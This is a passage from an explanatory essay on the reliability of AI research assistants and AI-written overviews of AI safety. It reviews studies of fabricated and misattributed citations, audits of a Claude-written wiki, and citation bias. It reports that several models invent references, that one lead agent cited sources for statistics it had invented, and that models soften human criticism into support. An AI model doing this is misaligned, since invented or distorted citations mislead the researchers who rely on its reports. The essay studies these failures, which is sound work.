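The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. But two other research groups, using different methods, also found many unsupported claims.

### Where in the search do errors arise?

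In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the whole search instead of checking only the final report. They tested deep-research tools from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source tool from Salesforce. They broke each run into single claims and actions, then compared the claims with the pages the tool had retrieved. They called a claim a fabrication if no retrieved page supported it, and a misattribution if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did.

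Depending on the tool, 10% to 15% of the claims were fabricated and 7% to 21% were misattributed. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because Zhan and colleagues chose the questions to provoke errors. Of the 100 questions, 75 had caused the most trouble for two other tools. The researchers altered the other 25 so that no correct answer existed.

Gemini's tool failed to recognise that any of the 25 unanswerable questions were unanswerable. Salesforce's tool recognised 80% of them, but failed to answer any of the 25 comparable questions that had an answer. A newcomer could encounter the problem with Gemini's tool by asking for a paper that proves a result when no such proof exists.

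Zhan and colleagues tested the claim-checking part of their method on two standard test sets. It was right on 95% of general factual claims and 87% of scientific ones. Two people also reviewed about 8,800 claims, actions and other items from 20 runs, and the researchers used the results to improve the method.

Errors early in a search could lead to more errors later. In Google's and OpenAI's tools, over 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the search. The tools also relied heavily on what they found first and used less of the later material, even when it was more relevant.

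Repetition also affected what the tools left out. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and found that, among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the tools ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. In a search on interpretability, an objection that appears in a single forum post would form a small group, while a popular idea repeated on ten pages would form a large one. A tool could find both and still leave out the objection.

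A better model may not solve this. When Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's tool and ran 20 of the questions, these patterns hardly changed.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source tools in which some agents summarise web pages, others combine the summaries into notes, and a lead agent puts together the final report. The researchers looked for sentences that needed a citation but had no adequate one, and traced each back to the agent that had introduced the error.

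Nvidia's AI-Q did best of the three, with adequate support for 59% of the sentences that needed a citation. The figure was 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. AI-Q and MS-Agent used stronger models for their lead agents, while TrajectoryKit ran entirely on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. TrajectoryKit's lead agent repeatedly cited sources for statistics it had invented.

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, agents that worked from one page at a time had error rates between 1% and 6%. But when AI-Q combined several pages, 71% of the sampled sentences in the combined notes had an error.

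AI-Q's lead agent introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of its errors were claims its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source.

This is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' finding that early errors spread, because the two studies measured different things. Zhan and colleagues looked at which errors led to others, while Hirsch and colleagues looked at where each faulty sentence first went wrong. Many of those sentences were unrelated to any earlier mistake. The studies also tested different tools.

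Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, the lead agent read excerpts from the original pages instead of the combined notes. In the other, it was told not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of adequately supported sentences from about 65% to 70%, a small gain given the uncertainty of about four percentage points in each score. The judge also agreed with human reviewers on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

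### Results with newer models

These results are somewhat old. Zhan and colleagues first posted theirs in January 2026, and the newest models that Onweller and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In a November 2026 comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran Codex and SurveyWeave on the same newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and still found far more statements without adequate citations in Codex's surveys. This suggests that the design of the tool still matters a great deal. Because this was a different test, it can't show whether models have improved since GPT-5.4.

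### arXiv's penalty for hallucinated references

Fabricated citations also appear in research papers. Tay describes an audit in which Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in papers from arXiv and three other repositories. They estimated that almost 147,000 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated.

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. As 404 Media reported, his examples included hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text.

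Two months later, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv was enforcing existing policy, not introducing a new rule. He also described a milder procedure after the ban than the one in Tay's account of the original announcement, which required any later paper to be accepted at a peer-reviewed venue first. Sigurðsson said that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is over, and that only some of them will have to submit peer-reviewed work. The restriction typically ends after three such papers.

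arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible for a paper. If the neuroscientist copied an unchecked reference list from an AI-written review into a joint paper, her colleagues could be suspended as well.

The penalty is much easier to apply to fabricated citations than to real ones that don't support the claim. A moderator can often find out that a paper doesn't exist with a quick search, but has to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't support a claim.

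Even fabricated citations may be hard to police. arXiv relies on detection software and reader complaints. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but warned that arXiv might not be able to enforce it at scale. In October, Gault (2026) reported that arXiv had also begun to limit the rate of submissions, which had doubled in two years and exceeded what its moderators could handle.

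## How accurate are AI-assisted overviews of AI safety itself?

None of the error rates in the previous section are specific to AI safety, but two overviews of the field give some direct evidence. Language models wrote all of the Longterm Wiki, an online encyclopedia. A human team produced the *Shallow review*, using AI for parts of the work. The neuroscientist might well use both, the wiki to look up an unfamiliar organisation and the review to see who works on what.

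### An encyclopedia written by Claude

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that builds tools for making estimates, runs the Longterm Wiki. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote most of its pages. The wiki covers AI safety topics, organisations and funders, with pages on Anthropic's investors and the OpenAI Foundation. QURI presented it as an early experiment in which pages may move and terms may be inconsistent.

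A basic page costs about $3 to $6 to make, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. A full academic survey made with SurveyWeave costs about $30. A small organisation can afford hundreds of pages at these prices, but they don't include the time a person would need to check the pages.

Claude also supplies many of the wiki's numbers and letter grades. QURI warns that a number without a citation may well be Claude's guess. A careful reader can see when a figure, such as a 30% chance of success for a research approach, has no source. But QURI also suggests asking another language model to summarise the relevant parts of the wiki, and that summary might present the 30% as an established estimate.

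The wiki is deliberately opinionated. It is meant to represent roughly the median view among longtermists and effective altruists, with a focus on what AI means for the future. Longtermists hold that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both have strongly influenced AI safety, so it helps newcomers to know how their supporters see the field. However, many AI researchers don't share their priorities. Every page has an importance rating, and someone who mainly studies the harms of present-day AI would probably rate many pages differently.

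Checking the citations can't show whether the wiki represents that median view well, or whether the view is right.

### The audit of June 2026

In June 2026, an AI checked 3,490 of the wiki's citations. These were its verdicts:

| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% |
| Unsupported | 234 | 6.7% |
| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% |

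The wiki's headline figure for citation accuracy is 83%, which counts citations with minor issues as accurate. If those are not counted as accurate, the figure is 57%. About one citation in seven was inaccurate or unsupported.

Which figure is more useful depends on how minor the issues are. A wrong month in the date of a funding announcement would rarely mislead anyone, but a slightly overstated research result is more serious because a newcomer may choose a project based on it. Overstated findings were also the most common fault among AutoSurvey's unsupported claims, so the 918 issues may not all be harmless.

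The strict figure falls within the 39% to 77% range that Onweller and colleagues found for proprietary models on general questions. The two checks used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that AI does much better or worse on AI safety than on other topics.

The checker can also make mistakes. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, an AI judge agreed with human reviewers on only about three quarters of the test sentences. If a tenth of the wiki's 1,990 "accurate" verdicts were wrong, the strict figure would drop to 51%. Mistakes in the other direction would raise it. People would have to recheck a random sample of the verdicts to find out which kind of mistake is more common.

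The audit also provides little information about Claude's guesses, because a citation check doesn't cover numbers without citations. A page could do well in the audit and still contain many unsupported estimates.

### Why another check gave 98%

The wiki also stores individual facts as separate records, such as an organisation's revenue, a researcher's year of birth or the location of a headquarters. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* reports an automated comparison of 10,239 records with outside sources, with verdicts dated May 2026. The software confirmed 7,562 records (74%), found issues with 1,363 and couldn't verify 1,314, including 265 with dead links.

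The same page gives an "accuracy rate" of 98%. It comes from this formula:

accuracy rate = confirmed / (confirmed + contradicted + outdated)

The software marked 141 records as contradicted and 28 as outdated, so the calculation is 7,562 / (7,562 + 141 + 28), or 97.8%. This leaves out every record the software couldn't verify and the other 1,194 records with issues, which appear to be those it could confirm only in part. Together, the two groups make up about a quarter of all records.

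Leaving unverifiable records out of the accuracy rate is partly reasonable, because a fact can be true even if the software can't confirm it. One such record gives San Francisco as an organisation's headquarters, which may well be correct. But another lists two internal codes under "founded by" instead of the founders' names. A reader can't learn anything from that record, yet it doesn't lower the accuracy rate.

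The partly confirmed records matter more, because the result would be about 86% if they counted as correct, as minor issues do in the June audit, and 74% if they counted as wrong. Either figure is a better guide than 98% to a newcomer's chance of finding a sound record.

The strict figure is higher for these records (74%) than for the citations (57%). One likely reason is that a birth year is much easier to check than a claim about what an experiment showed. Newcomers who want to understand a research dispute depend mostly on such claims, so the citation audit is the better guide for them.

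### How the Shallow review used AI

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers technical work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. It leaves out policy, misuse and several other subjects. By its own account, even within technical safety it mostly captured work that someone could already write a paper about, and missed much that was at an earlier stage.

According to the review's website (under *Methodology*), the team collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. It added every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post about AI, and links from conference pages, Twitter and four other people's collections. The published data contain about 3,300 candidate links.

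A language model then removed links that seemed irrelevant and sorted the rest into research agendas, groups of work with similar methods or aims. The team found that the model systematically left out relevant work, so it used a cautious version of the filter, then reviewed and reclassified all the remaining links by hand. The review included about 700 of more than 2,000 links to papers, organisations and posts. The team also added many by hand.

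This manual pass could easily correct a paper's category, but a paper the filter had already removed could be recovered only if someone remembered it or came across it again. Since the candidate links are public, an outside researcher could count how many relevant ones the filter dropped. That count would directly measure how well an AI filter covers AI safety, which the team's general remark about omissions doesn't do.

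The team also asked AI to reorganise the categories to fit the papers, and tried automated clustering. Neither worked well, so people decided how to divide the field, starting from the previous year's list.

People had little time for each work. The review has about 70 agendas and 800 links, or roughly 11 links per agenda. At two hours per agenda, that is about ten minutes per link, including the time to write the description and look for criticism. The entry on red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their weaknesses, lists 57 works, two of them twice. If the entry took the usual two hours, each work got about two minutes.

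### Invented titles in one entry

One of the agendas, "Neglected Approaches", describes the work of AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked ideas in alignment. A commenter on the review who called the company's papers "our actual outputs" pointed out that all three works listed there had invented titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The links were correct and led to real AE Studio works with other titles.

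The same entry listed the nonexistent critique mentioned in the first section, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". Its placeholder link contained "example-critique", which suggests that a language model had filled in a template. The reader thought the titles were plausible mixtures of AE Studio's themes and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem.

A link checker like the one Rao and colleagues used would not have caught the three wrong titles. A newcomer who clicked on one would probably have found the right paper, but if she had copied the titles into her own reference list, she would have cited three works that don't exist under those names.

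Another reader asked how much AI had helped to write the review. The authors replied that they had written it entirely themselves and had documented the specific ways they used language models. *Methodology* says that the team gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. These tasks included some of the final formatting and extracting metadata such as titles and authors.

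The authors may have written the descriptions themselves, with the false titles coming from one of these smaller tasks. The invented critique is harder to explain this way, because there was no real work to extract a title from. The authors' reply didn't say how any of the four titles got into the review.

The team did correct the entry, which now lists three real works, including "Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap". The space for critiques is empty, but AE Studio's work may still have critics, since the authors say that their coverage of technical criticism is probably "severely lacking" throughout the review.

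Other errors lasted longer. In July 2026, the review's entry on synthetic data for alignment (AI-generated data for training safer models) still credited at least two papers to the wrong people. It credited a paper on inoculation prompting, which asks a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, to Said Boulite and colleagues, though the review elsewhere credits Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The review also credits a paper on unsupervised elicitation to Haotian Jiang and colleagues in one place and to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in another.

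Wichers and Wen are probably the right names, since both are on the entry's list of researchers. None of the eight researchers on that list is credited with any of the entry's eight papers, so more of the credits may be wrong. A person or a model could have made these mistakes.

### What human review caught and missed

The *Shallow review* had much more human checking than most AI-written overviews get. Ten friends in AI safety read a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 researchers to skim the parts they knew best. According to an earlier version posted by Arb Research, the group behind the review, the team made last-minute additions before approaching the 50 researchers, and "Coverage was not perfect", so some entries may have had no expert reader.

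Even an expert could have missed the false titles, because they sounded right and their links worked. Someone who knew AE Studio's papers well was much more likely to notice them. The team asked people from most of the agendas that seemed to have no public work that year whether it had missed anything. The AE Studio entry already listed three works, so it may not have seemed to need that check.

The wiki's audit doesn't depend on the right person happening to read a page. An AI that opened each link and compared the page with the listed title would probably have caught all four faults in the AE Studio entry, and it could also have compared the authors' names. Automatically checking every reference is likely to work better for such errors than asking busy experts to skim a long document.

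Human review improved coverage and structure more than the wiki's audit did. The review's team noticed that the language model was omitting relevant papers and categorizing poorly, then did much of the selection and categorization by hand. The wiki's audit could not detect either problem because it covers only citations already on the page. It would be sensible to have software check every title, author and link, and have experts look for missing works and misleading categories.

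Neither case is a controlled test of AI assistance. Nobody ran the same audit on versions of the wiki pages written without AI, so the 57% doesn't measure how much worse, if at all, the AI was than a human author. The *Shallow review* has no error rate. Its known mistakes are the ones that a reader happened to notice or that show up when two entries disagree, and a random sample of its 800 links might turn up many more or almost none. The two projects are also connected, since QURI built the website for the *Shallow review*. Both come from people who know AI safety well, so a newcomer who asks a general chatbot for an overview may get a less accurate one.

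## Do the tools favour famous papers and soften criticism?

Accurate citations don't guarantee a balanced choice of works. When language models cite from memory, they usually favour famous papers more than human authors do, and they write fewer critical sentences. Web search didn't change the tone in the one model that researchers tested with it. The effect of web search on popularity bias is less clear and probably depends on how a tool ranks the papers it finds.

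### Citing from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first studies to measure the bias towards highly cited papers. The researchers took 166 machine learning papers that appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, hid the citations in each introduction, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a work for each one without search. About 64% of the suggestions were real. The real ones had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the works the papers had originally cited.

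Part of this gap could come from the method, because only real papers have citation counts and a model is more likely to get a famous title right than an obscure one. But the gap barely shrank, to 1,257, when the researchers compared each real suggestion with the human citation it replaced. It remained after they accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 10,000 papers from many fields. GPT-4o received each paper's title, abstract and publication details, and suggested as many references as the paper contained. Of the suggested references that were real, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the papers' own references.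 The suggestions were as close to each paper's subject as its own references were, so the model wasn't just listing famous papers at random.

However, about 29% of the real suggestions came up for more than one paper. If the neuroscientist asks a chatbot for reading on probes, then on circuits, then on sparse autoencoders, she may get several of the same papers each time and think the field is smaller than it is.

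The likely cause is that famous papers appear more often in training data, but *LLM-Metrics* (2026) gives this idea only modest support. It tested how well 17 models recalled 549 computer science papers and found a correlation of about 0.15 between recall and citation counts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, so the link could be stronger in larger ones.

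Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten models on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The AI topics included alignment techniques and safety benchmarks, but the results cover AI as a whole. The median confirmed reference had 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in these fields. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references were free to read, compared with about 50% to 55% of published research. The preference for free papers matters less in AI safety, where most papers are free on arXiv.

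The audit probably overstates popularity bias, because one set of prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" and the other for the most significant recent advances. A human expert given these prompts would also have answered with well-cited work. The comparisons with human reference lists are a fairer test of this bias. Naser also left out the largest models.

Still, the audit suggests that accuracy and popularity bias can go together, since a model that mostly cites famous papers has fewer chances to get a title wrong. GPT-5-mini invented the fewest references (11%), and its real ones had a median of 1,036 citations. Haiku 4.5 invented the most (57%), and its real ones had a median of only 362.

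The same trade-off affects one of Naser's methods for spotting fabricated citations. Titles that only one model gave matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models gave. A newcomer who kept only the titles that several models gave would avoid most fabricated citations, but would probably also lose real, little-known papers that only one model gave.

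By contrast, *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly cited less-cited studies when it wrote whole surveys from memory. A full survey needs dozens of references, so the model may have run out of famous papers to cite. The human-written surveys used for comparison were themselves highly cited and may have drawn on unusually prominent work.

### The masked-citation task

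In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, looking at both the choice of paper and the purpose of the citation. They used 1,746 papers from three 2025 language-processing conferences, all released after the models' training data ended. The papers contained almost 64,000 passages with citations.

For each passage, the researchers removed the sentence with the citation. They gave the model the sentences before and after it, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of missing works. The model had to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence. This let the researchers compare human and model citations at the same point in the same paper.

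Another language model then labelled each sentence as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, using only the wording and context, without the titles of the cited works. In one supporting citation, a paper on merging neural networks cites two interpretability papers as evidence that networks represent things as combinations of features. A contrasting citation presents a competing approach, a contradictory finding or a weaker method that the new paper improves on. A mentioning citation only gives background.

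In one passage, the human authors cited research showing that language models fail to use theory of mind, an understanding of what others think, when making decisions. GPT-5.1 named a different paper, wrote that this ability can emerge in large language models, and left out the failure to use it.

The table shows how the models did overall. The last column gives the share of citations that Liu and colleagues could match to a publication database. They checked unmatched titles from two of the models and found that most were invented or garbled.

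| Writer | Sentences that contrast | Human contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting | Citations matched to a real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | – | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% | 39.5% |

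All six models wrote fewer contrasting sentences than the human authors, with shares from 10.7% to 17.2%. They turned 12.5% to 31.1% of the human contrasting sentences into supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of the supporting sentences into contrasting ones. Five of the six also wrote more supporting sentences than the human authors, including GPT-5.1, whose share was 41%, compared with 21% for the humans.

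Three people also labelled a small sample, in case the labelling model had mistaken polite machine writing for approval. By majority vote, they labelled 26% of the human sentences as contrasting and 37% as supporting, compared with 18% and 55% of GPT-5.1's replacements. A lack of context doesn't seem to explain the softer criticism either, because GPT-5.1's share of contrasting sentences hardly changed when it received the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract.

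A lower share of contrasting sentences doesn't always mean the model left out criticism, because many of them only name an older method that the new one beats. The task is also harder than writing a review from papers the tool has just read. The model has to infer the paper's argument, which a human author already knows.

The models fell especially far short of human authors in discussion sections, where humans contrasted somewhat more than in the rest of their papers and every model contrasted less. Liu and colleagues suggest that models contrast more readily when they have concrete results to compare than when the case depends on argument alone. If so, the softening could be worse for AI safety disputes that experiments have not settled, such as whether researchers should try to reverse-engineer networks completely.

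### Fame, age and social distance

The models also chose more famous works than people did. For the same type of citation, the works they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations, depending on the model. DeepSeek had the largest ratio, and GPT-5.1's was 3.6. The gap was widest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where Qwen and Claude chose slightly less famous works than people did.

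The paper's abstract describes the preference for both popular and older papers as stronger in contrasting citations, but the detailed results show this only for age. The works that human authors cited for contrast were on average just over two years old, and the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model can't have learned about papers published after its training. But the gap was still largest for contrasting citations when Liu and colleagues counted only works from before 2024, which could have been in all six models' training data.

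In a fast-moving subfield, an objection that is three years older may be about a method researchers have since replaced. The neuroscientist could read a fair criticism of early sparse autoencoders and still not know the objections to current ones.

One advantage of the models was that they relied less than people did on the writer's own circle. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking any two who had written a paper together from 2015 to 2024. An author's own work is at distance 0, a co-author's at distance 1, and a co-author's co-author's at distance 2. Human citations had an average distance of 3.40, compared with 3.65 to 3.89 for the models. People cited their own work or a direct co-author's in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited work by the writer or a direct co-author in at most 1.6%.

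The researchers could trace such a connection for only about a quarter of the human citations, and people with few publications were the most likely to be missing. Citing close colleagues can also be justified, since they are often the experts. Even so, a newcomer could benefit from a tool whose citations aren't influenced by personal connections. If most of her reading comes from one laboratory, whose papers often cite one another, a model may point her to a group she hasn't heard of.

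Human reference lists are therefore an imperfect standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about tests that score a search tool by how many of the references in a human-written paper it finds. Part of the tools' shortfall came from people citing others in their own networks rather than from poor searching.

### What changes when a tool searches

A tool that searches for papers doesn't have to rely on titles recalled from training, so one cause of popularity bias should matter less. But the language model still writes the queries, selects from the results and describes the papers it selects.

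To test whether search changed the tone, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web access for 599 of the passages, selected so that a third of the human sentences were contrasting. Of GPT-5.1's sentences, 10.9% were contrasting without search and 10.2% with it. Search therefore didn't make the model more critical, although newer models or full research tools might behave differently. Liu and colleagues report only the tone for this test, not the citation counts or ages of the papers GPT-5.1 chose, so the results don't show whether search reduced popularity bias.

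A model can also be biased when it chooses papers from a list, so a fair search can still lead to a biased selection. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Jiangen He gave four models lists of 20 to 48 candidate papers and asked for the ten most relevant. Only the gender of the authors' names varied. When one gender outnumbered the other, GPT-4o favoured papers with male names. Three of the four models tended to favour men when men were the majority and the list had at least 30 papers. The experiment didn't test whether models favour famous papers.

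Evidence from actual use is more encouraging. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after Bing introduced an AI chat feature in February 2023. After that, Bing users opened a more diverse set of papers relative to Google users. In the same study, authors who used language models cited works that were about four and a half months newer on average and had fewer citations.

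This result measures something different from the memory experiments, which it seems to contradict. The authors could ignore a model's suggestions, and some may have used it only to polish their writing. They may also have differed from other authors in ways that affect what they cite. The Bing comparison is stronger evidence about search, but it shows only which papers people opened, and Bing's early chat feature was much simpler than a deep-research tool. It is therefore uncertain how strongly current deep-research tools favour famous papers.

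### Popularity as a ranking rule

Some designers deliberately make their tools favour well-known work. QUAL-SG, a survey generator by Bao and colleagues, does this through what they call quality-aware retrieval. It first finds papers with abstracts similar to the topic, then adds any work that at least two of those papers cite. This second step can find standard works that a topic search would miss. For example, a survey of deep learning needs the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the method for training neural networks, even though neither its title nor its abstract mentions deep learning.

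QUAL-SG then gives each paper an impact score:

S = αC + βA + γV

C measures how often others cite the paper, A the standing of its authors, and V the reputation of the journal or conference. The weights α, β and γ are adjustable. QUAL-SG ranks the papers separately by this score, by relevance to the topic, and by how much they differ from the other candidates. The average of a paper's three ranks determines whether the survey uses it.

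Suppose a critique of sparse autoencoders ranks 10th for relevance, 190th for impact and 40th for difference, an average of 80. A famous paper that ranks 60th, 1st and 100th averages about 54, so it ranks higher overall despite being much less relevant.

There is a good case for such a rule. Newcomers need the standard works because later papers assume readers know them, and critiques make little sense without them. Searching by similarity alone brought up many papers that were on topic but unimportant. In a test on 120 topics, QUAL-SG found 17.7% of the works cited in human surveys, compared with 6.9% for the similarity search. Its surveys covered 50% of the human surveys' key points, up from 42%.

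These gains don't all come from the impact score, because QUAL-SG also judged relevance and difference. SurveyForge's gain from ranking by citations alone is clearer evidence. But both tests give higher scores for agreement with human surveys, and the 120 surveys in the QUAL-SG test were highly cited, so their reference lists may favour established work more than most surveys' do.

Human evaluators found too little critical analysis in the generated surveys, even when the model received the references and outline of a human-written survey.

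### What a young subfield could lose

Citation ranking works best in a subfield old enough for its important papers to have collected citations. In a young one, such as AI control, citation counts may mostly reflect which papers came out first. SurveyForge partly corrects for this by grouping papers by date, but QUAL-SG's impact formula has no term for age.

The three parts of that formula can also penalise the same paper. If a student found a serious flaw in a popular way of monitoring AI agents and posted the result on arXiv, the paper would be new, with an unknown author and no prestigious venue. It would score badly on all three parts, even if every specialist in AI control had read it. SurveyWeave's rule for background papers could exclude it too, because that rule starts with the works cited by the largest number of core papers.

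Even if the report included the student's paper, the model might soften its criticism. It could turn "This monitor misses most attacks that are split into small steps" into "later work explored attacks on monitors". One such omission could make the whole report one-sided, and the neuroscientist might spend months building on the monitor before she discovered the flaw.

Algaba and colleagues warn that the effect could reinforce itself if models recommend famous papers, authors then cite them more, and later models learn from those citations. They didn't measure this loop, and the finding that authors who use language models cite less famous work is some evidence against it. But in a small subfield, fewer omissions would be enough for the effect to matter. If only two papers criticise a method and a review leaves out both, a newcomer may conclude that nobody disputes the method.

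## What happens to work published outside arXiv?

A tool can't return work that is missing from its index, whereas ranking by citations can move a little-known paper down the results but still includes it. Much AI safety research is at risk of being left out because researchers publish it on forums and laboratory websites. Collections built from citation records miss the most of this research. Tools that search the open web can read nearly all of it, though it is unclear how often they do.

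### Three citations to get in

The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* shows how a reasonable method can leave out a whole type of work. The former trader who built it started with about 350 seed papers from Claude's own search and existing lists. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of the seeds, and Claude kept roughly 3,000 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the reading, and the more expensive Opus 4.6 did the rest.

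The citation step follows a simple rule. Let S be the seed set and R(p) the works that a paper p cites, according to a citation database. The paper becomes a candidate if

|R(p) ∩ S| ≥ 3,

which means that at least three works are in both sets.

Suppose a researcher writes a critique of sparse autoencoders that discusses five of the seed papers. If the critique is on arXiv and the citation database parses its reference list correctly, the count is five and the critique becomes a candidate. If the researcher instead posts it on LessWrong with links to those papers, the database normally has no reference list for it, so the count is zero and Claude never sees the critique.

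The post would fail the rule even if a hundred papers cited it, because the rule counts the works a paper cites, not the works that cite it. Searching from the papers that cite the post, as SurveyWeave does for background papers, could reach it only if the citation database had a record of it.

The rule also disadvantages older papers, since a paper from 2020 can't cite a seed from 2023. This may be one reason the trader expected the database to have gaps, especially for 2020 and 2021. The trader also warned that the results lean towards the starting papers and underrepresent work without an arXiv version.

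Readers soon found missing work, including everything published in Distill, as well as the two Transformer Circuits papers whose arXiv copies have few citations. Most of the Transformer Circuits team's other papers were included. The low citation counts alone don't explain why these two were missing, because the rule ignores how often others cite a paper. Perhaps the citation database had incomplete reference lists for them, or they cited fewer than three seeds.

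A forum post could still get in as a seed, and Claude's first search found a couple. The trader agreed that this was not enough but had no systematic way to choose more. One reader offered to name authors whose posts were worth including, which would probably find good posts but make the collection depend on one person's taste. The trader promised to work on the Distill gap, let readers submit missing papers, and later began adding forum posts and blogs from an existing collection, the Alignment Research Dataset.

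The trader thinks that most of the papers in the database are not substantive and were written mainly to build academic reputations. If so, a rule based on academic citations was an awkward choice, since it favours such work. The owner could still use the database as intended, to find papers by technique or dataset for a new project, but it is less suitable as an overview of the field.

### What each index takes in

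Semantic Scholar is the most important index to check, because several of the best-known research assistants rely on it. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The index collects records from more than 50 sources, including arXiv, academic publishers and its own web crawler. Software then extracts the text of each PDF, finds the bibliography and splits it into entries. It compares the title and authors in each entry with the papers in the database, and a match becomes a citation link. In 2023 the database had about 2.4 billion such links.

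A forum post usually has no PDF, so the software has no bibliography to read. When an arXiv paper cites the post, the software can't link the citation to the post unless the database already has a record of it. The crawler might pick up a laboratory's report if it is a PDF, but Transformer Circuits publishes its articles as web pages. Kinney and colleagues don't report how many forum posts or web-only papers the database holds, and the process may have changed since 2023.

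*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five AI companies and six US universities. It found that OpenAlex included most arXiv papers but omitted papers published on company websites, and had none from Anthropic. The researchers therefore collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own sites. They then had to fill in missing abstracts and citation counts from other sources, and 92 works in the final dataset still had no abstract.

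In the completed dataset, Anthropic's work on safety and reliability had far more citations than that of any of the six universities. Anthropic would not have appeared if the dataset had used OpenAlex alone.

Missing affiliation data may explain part of the gap. Many Anthropic papers are on arXiv, so OpenAlex probably has some of them without recording that their authors work at Anthropic. A search by title might then find a paper that a search by institution misses, but it wouldn't help with work that appears only on the company's website.

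Google Scholar lists some forum posts. An informal search once returned about 48 links from the Effective Altruism Forum, a site closely related to LessWrong, some with the wrong titles. Google's software infers a post's title and author if the page doesn't label them in a format it recognizes. It may find some posts only because academic papers cite them. A newcomer may therefore find forum posts in Google Scholar, but finding none on a topic doesn't mean that nobody has written about it.

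Combining several indexes, as Elicit does, adds little coverage of forum posts if the tool then leaves out non-academic publications. Elicit cites a 2025 study of 1,249 papers behind international clinical guidelines, in which OpenAlex covered 98.6% and Semantic Scholar 98.3%. Those figures come from medicine, where the important evidence is mostly in journals. Even there, Elicit warns that automated searches may find less of the grey literature (reports and other work outside academic publishing). In AI safety, a tool could have nearly every journal article and still miss one side of a dispute if that side's work was published outside journals.

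### Two maps of the field

The choice of sources can change what the field seems to be about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of academic publications, for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works, which added some research from arXiv. They found roughly 2,800 papers and kept 383 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts.

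They sorted these papers into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as blurred or mislabelled images that make a classifier fail. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour. Its two representative papers were about corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, and about agents that can change their own code, both of which are central topics on the Alignment Forum.

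Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, had mapped the field from very different sources: 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They computed an embedding for each title and abstract, then used software to group the works into five clusters of similar texts.

| | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Kirchner and colleagues |
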